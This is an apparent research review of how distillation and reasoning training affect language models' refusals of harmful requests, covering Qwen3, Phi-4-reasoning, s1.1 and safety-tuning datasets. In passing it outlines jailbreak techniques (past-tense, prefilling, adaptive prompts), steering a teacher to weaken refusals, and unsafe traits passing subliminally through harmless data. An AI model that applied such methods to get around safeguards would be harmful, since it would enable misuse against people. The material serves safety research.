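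Kini and colleagues also measured how far each 1.5-billion-parameter model's output had drifted from the chat model's. On harmless ethics questions, the KL divergence was 410 for s1.1, 27 for DeepSeek's student and 19 for a model trained by reinforcement learning. They found that models with more drift tended to behave worse. However, the measure sums differences over the whole response, so longer reasoning traces raise it, and three models are too few to show that drift causes the worse behavior.

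The measure closest to a harmful-response rate covers only DeepSeek's students. On HADES, a set of malicious requests, 80% of the chat models' responses were safe, compared with 20% of the students'. Most of the students started from base models, so distillation can't explain the whole gap. The paper gives no matching figure for reinforcement learning, so it can't show which method better preserves refusals.

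The toxicity results for reinforcement learning do look bad. Measured against their own chat counterparts, those models rose by an average of 22 points, more than the 18-point rise for s1.1. But the group is a poor test of reinforcement learning, because some of its members had been through distillation first. DeepScaleR, the smallest, began as DeepSeek's 1.5B student. Its scores are almost the same as that student's:

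| Measure | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Stereotyping | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Refusing harmless ethics questions | 49.8 | 46.4 |

Reinforcement learning after distillation changed DeepScaleR's behaviour only a little, which fits the small changes that Cho and colleagues measured in chat models. Alibaba distilled another model in the group, Qwen3-4B, from larger Qwen3 models.

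## Qwen3's small models: whether a teacher's refusals pass to the student

Alibaba released eight Qwen3 models in 2025 but used reinforcement learning on only two, the ones with 32 and 235 billion parameters. The other six, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, learned by distillation from larger Qwen3 models. They started from base models, so any habit of refusing must have come from their original training text or from their teachers. They are therefore a useful test of the inheritance hypothesis that Microsoft's researchers raised with Orca 2.

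### Distillation in two phases

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the two largest models. Alibaba first fine-tuned them on long reasoning traces, then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on 3,995 problems. Further fine-tuning taught them to answer with or without a reasoning trace, as the user chooses. The last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using tools.

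Some rewards in the last stage of the teachers' training came from a reward model fitted to human preferences, which is a form of RLHF. But the reward model's stated aims were helpfulness, engagement and style, and the report lists no reward for refusing harmful requests. The human raters may still have preferred responses that refused some requests.

The smaller models skipped all four stages. In the first phase of their distillation, Alibaba trained them on the teachers' written answers, as DeepSeek did with its students. In the second, on-policy phase, the student wrote its own answer to each prompt, and training moved its probability for every next token towards the teacher's. One common form of this objective is

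$$\min_q\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is the student's answer, and $q$ and $p$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. (Alibaba doesn't specify which way round it measured the divergence.)

To measure the benefit, Alibaba took an 8-billion-parameter student after the first phase and continued its training in two ways, using only mathematics and code prompts:

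| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (code) | GPQA (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the computing time. It also raised the share of AIME 2024 problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left that share unchanged. Alibaba used the same two phases again for its small image-and-text models, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

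The benchmarks that the Qwen3 report groups under "alignment" measure instruction following, writing and general preference, but not refusals, so evidence on harmful requests has to come from other sources.

### How often the students answer harmful requests

Published rates for the students range from 1% to over 40%, depending mostly on the prompts. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) used AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, used MultiJail, which has 3,150 prompts in ten languages. *REACT* (2026) used 273 of StrongREJECT's requests. Alibaba's own *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) used 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, and its figures were the baseline for later safety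 training.

| Student | Test | Reasoning trace | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench | Off | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench | On | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | Not stated | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | StrongREJECT | On | 18–23% |
| Qwen3-4B | WildJailbreak | Off | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | WildJailbreak | On | 41.0% |

The harmful rate also depends on the judge. A second judge model rated the same WildJailbreak answers much more harshly, at 52.5% harmful without reasoning and 56.2% with it. The StrongREJECT range comes from five measurements of the same unmodified model, so a five-point gap on that benchmark means little. The MultiJail rate makes Qwen3-8B look safer than it is, because 87% of its Swahili answers were garbled or irrelevant, and those don't count as harmful.

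Turning reasoning on made both students slightly less safe in these tests. *SafeRBench* (2025) found the same for the smallest and largest Qwen3 models but the opposite for the mid-sized ones, so reasoning's effect on safety across the family remains unsettled.

Qwen3-8B seems safer than DeepSeek's students. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured an average StrongREJECT score of 0.48 for it, against 0.62 for the Llama 8B student and 0.65 for the Qwen 7B student, on prompts, many of them borderline. All three models started from base models and had no reinforcement learning of their own. But they differ in base model, teacher, data and whether they had an on-policy phase, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

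As with DeepSeek's students, there are no results for the starting model on the same tests. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, tested three Qwen3 base models before any post-training and found average harmful-response rates across seven benchmarks of 30.4% for the 1.7B, 34.1% for the 4B and 25.4% for the 8B. Compared with the 8B base model's rate, the student's 1% to 3% on AdvBench would suggest a real gain in refusals, but its 18% to 23% on StrongREJECT would suggest hardly any. Neither comparison is reliable, because the tests and judges differ. The base model may also have learned some refusals already, since its training text included material that Alibaba had generated with Qwen2.5 models, some of it in question-and-answer form.

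### What inheritance depends on

If students really do inherit their teacher's refusals, the developer pays for safety tuning once and every smaller model gets it free.

The first weakness in this argument is that the teacher does not reliably refuse. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest Qwen3 model, on 120 harmful prompts with reasoning on. It answered 30.0% of them harmfully, and half in categories such as cybercrime and misinformation. A student that copied this teacher perfectly would answer harmfully just as often.

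The second is the choice of prompts, because the objective above is an average over the training set $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains harmful requests, the student is penalised whenever it starts to comply where the teacher would have refused. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only mathematics and code, no term in the objective compares the two models on a harmful request, so the student could match its teacher perfectly in training and still behave quite differently when someone asks for a bomb recipe. The student therefore inherits refusals only if the distillation data includes harmful prompts or the behaviour transfers in some other way. Alibaba doesn't describe the prompts it used for the released students, so it is unknown whether they included harmful requests.

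If training includes those prompts, the on-policy phase may help. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) distilled a 1.7-billion-parameter model from a teacher of the same size whose earliest training included safety data. On-policy distillation passed on more of the teacher's safety than training on the teacher's text, which could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety post-training would. A plausible reason is that in on-policy distillation the teacher corrects the openings the student actually writes, rather than demonstrating openings the student would never write.

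### An aligned teacher and harmless data

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested distillation without harmful prompts. They distilled chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, each from a larger chat model in the same family, so both teacher and student had already had safety tuning. The prompts came from Dolly, the ordinary instruction dataset that Fraser and colleagues used. Half of the training loss fitted Dolly's reference answers, and the other half pulled the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones.

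They also varied the prompt template. Chat models normally receive text wrapped in special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. One version of each student trained with these markers and another without them. Both then faced the safety tests with the markers in place, as in normal use. The table gives percentages of harmful answers:

| Student | Test | Before | Trained without markers | Trained with markers |
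|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

With the normal chat format, every student became less safe on both tests, even though its teacher was safety-tuned and its training data was harmless. Gemma's rate of unsafe responses on SORRY-Bench more than tripled.

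The teacher's probabilities gave no consistent protection either. Plain SFT on the same data, with no teacher, gave almost the same results as training with one for Gemma on SORRY-Bench (53.2%) and Qwen on HarmBench (31.9%). Llama did much better on HarmBench without a teacher (22.5%) than with one (39.8%). These results are evidence against a strong version of the inheritance hypothesis, in which a teacher passes on its caution through everything it teaches.

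Training without the markers preserved much more safety, and Budathoki and colleagues suggest that developers consider it. But those students also learned less. Gemma's score for matching reference answers rose by 1.3 points without the markers and 7.8 with them. Internal measurements are consistent with the model's behaviour in chat format having changed less. After training without the markers, the direction in its activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts stayed almost identical to the starting model's (a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99), compared with 0.53 to 0.75 after training with them.

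Some of the damage also seems to have carried over to prompts without the markers. When the researchers ran SORRY-Bench without them, the Gemma student trained with markers gave 41.0% harmful answers, against 19.9% for its starting model. The Qwen student trained with markers gave 54.1%, slightly less than the 57.7% for the one trained without them. Anyone who downloads an open model can choose the format, so training with markers is weak protection against deliberate misuse.

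In Budathoki and colleagues' results, the damage appears to depend on the combination of teacher and student templates, though they attribute it mainly to the student's. When only the Llama student's template included the markers, the HarmBench rate was 13.4%, compared with 39.8% when both templates did. Perhaps a teacher given a different format provides a poorer signal, so the student learns less from it.

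The study has no mathematics or reasoning data and no on-policy phase, so it bears most directly on the first phase of Qwen3's recipe.

### Distilling refusals in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues met the condition that Budathoki and colleagues left out. They tried to make three chat models safer by teaching them to refuse in many languages. Their teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, gave harmful answers to only 3.1% of MultiJail's prompts. They had it answer about 28,000 prompts from another multilingual safety set, then trained the three models on those answers for two passes, again with LoRA.

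All three came out with higher harmful-response rates on MultiJail. The researchers suspected the teacher's more elaborate answers, which discussed a sensitive topic carefully instead of simply declining. A judge model classed 33% of the answers as such "boundary" cases and 57% as simple refusals. Training on the simple refusals alone gave much better results:

| Student | Before | All answers | Simple refusals only |
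|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's rise with the full data was not statistically significant over repeated runs. The rises for Gemma and Qwen3-8B were significant, with averages of 19.7% and 8.6%. Gemma did about as badly (19.8%) when the researchers updated all its weights, so LoRA did not cause its rise.

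Part of Qwen3-8B's increase in harmful answers may reflect better language skills. After training, its share of garbled answers in Swahili fell by about 10 points, and its share of harmful answers rose by about the same amount. About two thirds of its overall increase came from Swahili, Javanese and Bengali, the three languages with the least training text. Gemma's increase was large in every group of languages, so better language skills can't explain the main result.

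The result from the cleaned data is the most useful finding here. A student can learn to engage with a harmful topic and give some information, as a careful teacher does, without learning the judgement that kept the teacher's answer harmless. A flat refusal is much easier to copy safely. Including harmful prompts in the distillation data is therefore not enough, because the form of the teacher's answers also matters. A student may learn safe behaviour less well from a well-aligned teacher that gives nuanced answers than from one that refuses outright.

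There are two reasons for caution. Gemma's rate more than doubled even with the cleaned data, which the paper attributes partly to forgetting. The main results also include no test of over-refusal, the obvious risk of training a model only on short refusals. GSM8K scores fell by 5 to 8 points in all three students, and cleaning the data barely changed that.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

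Research on subliminal learning suggests that a trait can also pass to a student through unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

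König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested whether a teacher's weakened refusals pass to its student. They weakened the refusals by shifting the teacher's activations, had the teacher answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. They trained a control student on the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts. The transfer ratio is the difference between the student's and the control's harmful-response rates, divided by the increase in the teacher's rate after weakening.

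With the strongest weakening, the Qwen2.5 teacher's rate on 100 harmful prompts rose from 4% to 92%. Its student reached 60%, and the control student 6%, so the ratio is

$$\tau = \frac{60 - 6}{92 - 4} \approx 0.61.$$

Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate stayed low for longer. It was only 5% when the teacher's rate was 45%, but reached 33% when the teacher's rate was 97%, a ratio of 0.32.

These are large effects from harmless data. They may not be subliminal in the sense of the cat experiment, because a teacher with weakened refusals may also answer ordinary questions more eagerly, and a student could pick up that style from the visible text. The study also had no control that shifted the teacher's activations in a random direction. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested models that act through software tools against a control with matching format, and found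 unsafe behaviour 20 points more common in the student. Its results varied widely between training runs.

If the teacher and student share a starting model, even correct and harmless mathematics traces could pass on the teacher's willingness to help with crimes, and no content filter would catch it. A developer would take this risk by turning a chat model into a reasoning model, losing its refusals in the process, and then using it to write traces for a fresh copy of the original chat model.

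Most reasoning students don't share a base model with their teacher. König and colleagues note that earlier work suggests the effect may fail when the base models are fundamentally different. DeepSeek-R1 has a different base model from its Qwen and Llama students and from s1.1. Qwen3's small models belong to the same family as their teachers, but they have different sizes and separate base models, and the largest teacher also has a different architecture from most of them. The LoRA paper argues that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. If so, the risk is narrower still, because developers who update all of a student's weights might not see the effect at all.

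Subliminal learning is therefore a poor explanation for s1.1's lost refusals and an equally poor reason to expect that R1's mathematics traces passed on its safety training. Most of the experiments also don't test whether a student can inherit refusals. They show unsafe habits passing to a student that used to refuse, and nobody in these studies tried to give a base model refusals through harmless text alone. The closest to an encouraging result comes from König and colleagues' control students, which trained on harmless answers from an intact copy of themselves. Their harmful-response rates rose by only one or two points.

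## Phi-4-reasoning and Safe-s1.1: safety examples mixed into the reasoning data

Developers can add refusal examples to the distillation data rather than depend on the student to inherit refusals, and this requires no extra training stage. In a controlled test on s1.1, adding 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning traces cut the harmful-response rate from 80.2% to 4.9%. Microsoft had already mixed in safety data on a much larger scale for Phi-4-reasoning, released in April 2025, but published very little about how well it worked.

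Mixing adds a second sum to the training loss. If $R$ is the set of reasoning examples and $S$ the set of safety examples, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(s,u)\in R}\sum_{j} \log p(u_j \mid s, u_{<j}) \;-\; \sum_{(s,u)\in S}\sum_{j} \log p(u_j \mid s, u_{<j}).$$

The loss now rises if the student becomes less likely to refuse the requests in $S$, but the student may still not generalise from those requests to others.

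### How Microsoft made the safety data

Phi-4-reasoning has 14 billion parameters and started from Phi-4, a chat model that Microsoft had already safety-tuned. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million prompts with responses from OpenAI's o3-mini. Most of the data covers mathematics, science and code, and the researchers chose questions near the limit of what Phi-4 could solve.

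For the safety data, the researchers collected prompts from sources Microsoft had used for earlier models. They added detailed guidelines to each prompt, on topics such as security, ethics and sensitive subjects, and o3-mini wrote a reasoning trace and an answer that followed them. The researchers then deleted the guidelines before training, so that the student would learn the behaviour without needing the instructions. Microsoft had used the same technique, called prompt erasing, to teach Orca 2 problem-solving strategies. Arindam Mitra, the Orca 2 paper's lead author, worked on the data for both models.

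Phi-4-reasoning still tends to repeat versions of the guidelines in its traces. The researchers trained it to keep both the guidelines and the trace out of its final answer, but anyone who runs the open model can read the trace.

Microsoft has not said how much of Phi-4-reasoning's dataset concerned safety. The technical report gives only totals, 1.4 million pairs and 8.3 billion tokens. In a data summary from November, Microsoft (2025) lists safety among the contents and gives the total as between 1 billion and 1 trillion tokens. In Tülu 3, nearly 12% of the SFT prompts concerned safety, and the share in Phi-4-reasoning could be similar or a hundred times smaller.

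### A "minor regression" with no figures

Abdin and colleagues tested the finished model with the same automated conversations that Microsoft had used on Orca 2, covering jailbreaks, harmful content and leaks of intellectual property. They report a "minor regression" from Phi-4 but give no defect rates for either model, whereas the Orca 2 paper gave nine from the same method. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Model Card* (2025) refers readers to the technical report for details. It also describes testing by the company's red team, which tries to make models misbehave before release, but gives no results.

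If "minor" means a few points, Phi-4 kept most of its refusals after training on 1.4 million examples, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost most of its refusals after training on 1,000. The safety data is the obvious explanation, but we can't attribute the whole difference to it because the two cases also differ in teacher, starting model and test. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, since the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of s1.1 were also unsafe.

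The missing control is a version of Phi-4-reasoning trained without safety data, and Microsoft seems to have trained something close to it. A chart of its trial runs shows that Microsoft added safety data to the mixture only in the last run, after the mathematics and code data. The chart shows reasoning scores but not safety scores.

Another trial compared two starting models, Phi-4 and an earlier version of it from before chat training. After reasoning training, both did about equally well on reasoning, but the model trained from Phi-4 was slightly safer. Abdin and colleagues attribute this to Phi-4's earlier safety tuning and chose Phi-4 as their starting model for that reason. The small gap is hard to interpret because they don't say whether these runs included safety examples. Such examples may have made both models fairly safe, or, if there were none, reasoning training may have undone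 most of Phi-4's earlier safety tuning and left both about equally unsafe.

Abdin and colleagues also warn that judge models struggle with long reasoning traces. A trace may restate a problem or explore an extreme case, which can lead the judge to flag safe text or miss unsafe text. A small measured regression could therefore be partly a grading error.

### Better at labelling toxic text

The table shows the report's figures for the percentage of ToxiGen's statements that each model correctly labelled as toxic or neutral. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning after a short run of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems.

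| Statements | Phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 72.6 | 86.7 | 77.3 |
| Neutral | 90.0 | 84.7 | 90.5 |
| Average | 81.3 | 85.7 | 83.9 |

Phi-4-reasoning caught more of the toxic statements but wrongly flagged 15.3% of the neutral ones, up from 10.0%. ToxiGen has equal numbers of both kinds, and the average rose by 4.4 points, so the model got somewhat better at telling them apart as well as quicker to call statements toxic. With more false alarms, a company using the model as a content filter would remove more harmless text about minority groups.

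These results don't show whether Phi-4-reasoning would write toxic text on request. Labelling toxic text tests comprehension, which reasoning training may well improve, and a model that understands hate speech better could also write more persuasive hate speech. A model can also lose most of its refusals and still be good at recognising harm, as s1.1 was.

### Phi-4-mini-reasoning

In the same month, Microsoft released Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a smaller reasoning model with 3.8 billion parameters. It was one of the nine reasoning models that Yong and Bach found unsafe.

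Phi-4-mini-reasoning's reasoning data almost certainly contained no safety examples. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, list eight public datasets of mathematics and other reasoning problems, and some unnamed in-house questions. Where a dataset had no reasoning traces, they kept only the mathematics questions and had DeepSeek-R1 write about eight solutions to each. Microsoft's model card, *Phi-4-mini-reasoning*, describes the data as "exclusively" synthetic mathematics, but adds that it included part of the SFT data for the starting model, Phi-4-Mini. That part could have contained refusals, though "exclusively" suggests that Microsoft took only the mathematics. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier, experimental reasoning version and mentions no safety data for it either.

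The model card could easily give the opposite impression. Its safety section describes a "robust" approach combining SFT, DPO and RLHF, but attributes it to the Phi-4 family as a whole. The same description appears in NVIDIA's *microsoft phi 4 mini instruct*, a page about the chat version of Phi-4-Mini. Microsoft probably started from that chat version. If so, the model had received RLHF for safety and then lost much of the benefit during reasoning training.

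Microsoft tested the reasoning model for harmful content and jailbreaks before releasing it, but neither the technical report nor the model card gives any results. The report refers readers to the model card for more information, but the card repeats the report's passage word for word, including that referral.

The later stages of training didn't cover safety either. After two rounds of distillation, Xu and colleagues used DPO on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, then reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The full training process raised the model's MATH-500 score from 71.8% to 94.6%.

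Only one of the two Phi models was trained with safety data, but they differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate its effect. The smaller model had a different teacher and trained on about 150 billion tokens, compared with 16 billion for the larger one. Yong and Bach didn't test Phi-4-reasoning, so the two models also have no shared benchmark for harmful requests.

### The vision model

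In March 2026, Microsoft released a version of Phi-4-reasoning that also accepts images. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes three training stages, with dedicated safety data in the last. That stage had 3.2 million examples, compared with 62.8 million in the main stage, and also covered long documents and tasks involving several images. The safety data included hateful memes, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and examples of safe reasoning under adversarial prompts. The report doesn't give the number of safety examples.

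This time Microsoft published defect rates of 1.4% for text prompts and 4.5% for prompts with images. The model had already been safety-tuned on text twice, first as Phi-4 and then as Phi-4-reasoning, which may be why the rate was lower for text prompts.

Both rates are low, but Aneja and colleagues don't report the number of prompts or Phi-4-reasoning's rate on the same test, so the size of the "minor regression" can't be worked out from these rates. They also report no over-refusal score in the safety section.

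### Fifty examples among a thousand

Unlike the Phi models, Safe-s1.1 has a control. Yong and Bach took the 1,000 traces used for s1.1 and added different numbers of examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 harmful requests with traces that check each request against written policies. They retrained from the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the same settings, so the added safety examples were the only planned difference between s1.1-7B and Safe-s1.1-7B.

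Fifty safety examples, just under 5% of the mixture, were enough to make Safe-s1.1-7B refuse most harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to about 15 of StrongREJECT's 313 requests, compared with about 251 for s1.1-7B. Yong and Bach report refusal rates above 95% on their safety benchmarks, which also included SORRY-Bench. The safety examples accounted for well under 1% of the training tokens if the one STAR-1 example printed in the paper is typical. That example has about 200 words, while the s1 examples average about 4,700 tokens.

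The researchers found no loss of accuracy on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and show the scores in a chart. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a drop of three or four points could easily go undetected, but a large loss of reasoning ability is unlikely.

An improvement of 75 points is also far too large to be an accident of one training run. It is strong evidence that reasoning training doesn't have to destroy refusals, and that a developer can preserve them with SFT alone, without a final safety stage or a reward model. It doesn't show whether mixing works better than adding the same examples afterwards. Yong and Bach point out that they needed far fewer examples than the STAR-1 researchers, who trained on the full set after distillation, but they didn't try adding 50 examples at that stage.

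The largest gap in the evaluation is that Yong and Bach don't report how often Safe-s1.1 refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. Its mathematics scores show only that it doesn't refuse everything.

### Jailbreaks and a Llama model

All the added safety examples used plain harmful requests, so jailbreaks test whether the training generalises. Yong and Bach tried three on StrongREJECT. The adaptive attack wraps the request in a prompt designed to defeat refusals, the past-tense attack asks how people used to do the harmful thing, and the prefilling attack starts the model's answer for it. They also used WildJailbreak, whose disguised requests draw on thousands of tactics. To check that the result wasn't peculiar to Qwen, they repeated the training with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table gives percentages of harmful answers:

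| Test | s1.1-7B | Llama, s1 data | Safe-s1.1-7B | Llama, s1 data plus 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 80.2 | 81.7 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive attack | 85.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 16.7 |
| Past-tense attack | 88.6 | 89.4 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Prefilling attack | 92.1 | 93.8 | 14.6 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 94.1 | 19.7 | 24.6 |

The result held for Llama, though its harmful-response rates were slightly higher on most tests. Jailbreaks roughly tripled Safe-s1.1's rate, but it stayed far below s1.1's. Yong and Bach don't give the original Qwen model's rates under these attacks, so their data doesn't show whether the 50 examples restored all of that model's resistance to jailbreaks or only part of it.

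More examples of the same kind hardly helped. With all of STAR-1, the Llama model's rate was 7.8% on plain requests and 21.4% on WildJailbreak. Yong and Bach conclude that safety data also needs to include disguised requests. RECAP, a reinforcement learning method, did much better, with rates of 0.3% and 11.3%. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning can add protection, but RECAP also uses different training data, so the improvement may not come from the algorithm.

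### Excuses that no longer lead to harmful answers

Yong and Bach found that Safe-s1.1 still self-jailbreaks in about 37% of its safe outputs, meaning that the traces contain excuses for answering. In their example, a user asks how to write a virus that infects a computer at startup. The trace includes the ideas that the model could discuss the subject in a historical context and that the user may be curious or studying, but it then returns to the rule against malicious software, and the model refuses.

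If excuses were enough by themselves to cause s1.1's harmful answers, Safe-s1.1 should have kept complying, since it kept producing them. Safe-s1.1 scored lower than s1.1 on the compliance direction in its activations, which suggests that the safety examples worked mainly by reducing the model's tendency to comply, so that an excuse was no longer enough to produce a harmful answer. Some of the 37% may also be harmless deliberation, since a careful model would weigh a safe alternative before refusing.

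The trace about the virus also refers to "the policies", although the user's request contains none. Similarly, Phi-4-reasoning tends to repeat its deleted guidelines. Both models were trained on traces that applied written rules, and both seem to have learned to recite rules as well as follow them. The recited rules may help a developer who monitors the traces, but they could be inaccurate.

### How far fifty examples might go

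Fifty safety examples may not be enough for other students. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already refuse, and s1.1 could still recognise harmful requests, so the examples may only have had to reinforce existing behaviour. Most of DeepSeek's students started from base models, which would have had to learn to refuse from scratch.

It is also unclear whether safety depends on the number of safety examples or on their share of the data. Matching Safe-s1.1's share in a dataset the size of Phi-4-reasoning's would take about 70,000 safety examples. That is feasible, since a teacher model can write them, but it is a different task from picking 50.

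Training very small student models on s1's thousand traces can make them worse at reasoning. When Xu and colleagues trained Phi-4-Mini on that data, its MATH-500 score fell from 71.8% to 47.0%. They got good results only with far more data, and nobody has published a test of how many safety examples a model that small would need mixed into that larger dataset.

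## Supervised safety tuning added after distillation, and what it costs

Developers can mix refusals into the distillation data only if they haven't yet trained the student. Those who start from a finished reasoning model, such as one of DeepSeek's students, have to fine-tune it again. Several teams did this in 2025 using SFT on harmful requests paired with safe reasoning traces and answers. Most reduced the rate of harmful answers to plain requests to a few percent, without a reward model.

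Safety tuning uses the same training loss as distillation but applies it to safety examples, usually with no term to preserve the student's ability in mathematics or code. The resulting drop in average reasoning accuracy, called the safety tax, ranged from almost nothing to 39 points.

### SafeChain: safe traces from a reasoning model

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, February 2025) took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, some harmful and some harmless, and used DeepSeek's 70B student to generate five answers to each. It kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged all five answers safe, then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples. For comparison, it also paired the same prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, which writes no reasoning trace.

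They fine-tuned DeepSeek's Qwen 7B and Llama 8B students on each set. These are the percentages for the Qwen student:

| Test | Untuned | SafeChain | GPT-3.5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | 63.6 | 46.6 | 4.8 |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 50.4 | 38.8 | 3.2 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 79.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 |

SafeChain preserved the student's reasoning, but the student still answered nearly half of StrongREJECT's requests. The GPT-3.5 answers almost eliminated harmful responses and cut the coding score by more than half. The Llama student showed the same pattern. (Its AIME 2024 score rose from 5 problems to 13 out of 30 after SafeChain, while the Qwen student's fell from 12 to 10, so changes on that test mean little.)

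SafeChain's filter probably explains its weak effect on safety. The filter keeps a prompt only if all five of the model's answers are safe. If each answer is safe with probability $q$, the prompt passes with probability $q^5$, which is 59% for $q = 0.9$ but only 3% for $q = 0.5$, so the filter discards most of the prompts that the model handles badly. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested the same rule by training Qwen3-8B on its own answers. The model's average error rate, over three tests of harmful answers and one of over-refusal, rose from 19.6% before training to 21.3% after.

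### *Safety Tax*: a loss of 31 points

A month after SafeChain, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, reported a much higher price. They fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples of two kinds. One set came from SafeChain's plain harmful prompts. The other, DirectRefusal, paired harmful questions with a short, fixed trace and a flat refusal. They measured harm on 1,000 questions from BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts. All figures are percentages:

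| Model | Measure | Untuned | DirectRefusal | SafeChain subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Harmful answers | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| | GPQA | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B student | Harmful answers | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| | GPQA | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| LIMO-32B | Harmful answers | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| | GPQA | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 |

s1.1-32B's average score on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% after safety tuning with DirectRefusal. The chat model it was trained from scored 40.8%, so safety tuning removed more than reasoning training had added. Tuning with the SafeChain subset lowered s1.1's average by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. The same subset lowered the GPQA score of LIMO, another model trained on a small set of reasoning examples, by 8 points without making it any safer.

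Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety tuning follows reasoning training. Within weeks, two other teams had results that suggested otherwise.

### RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1: a loss of a few points at most

Both teams worked on DeepSeek's five smaller student models and used the full R1 to generate the safe traces, but they disagreed about how to get good traces from it.

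Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, found that giving R1 detailed safety policies could be counterproductive, because R1 sometimes reasoned that a request belonged in a more lenient category. They therefore chose prompts whose harmful aim was obvious and told R1 to refuse clearly whenever a risk was apparent. They then discarded responses without an explicit refusal, which left 10,000 examples with direct requests and 5,000 with jailbreaks.

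Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, kept the policies and filtered the results heavily. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and cut them to 40,961 by removing near-duplicates. R1 answered each request after being given the policy for its category. GPT-4o then scored every response on safety, on whether it applied the right rules, and on the logic of its reasoning trace. The researchers kept the 2,368 responses with full marks on all three, then reduced these to 1,000 by removing examples from the most common sources and categories.

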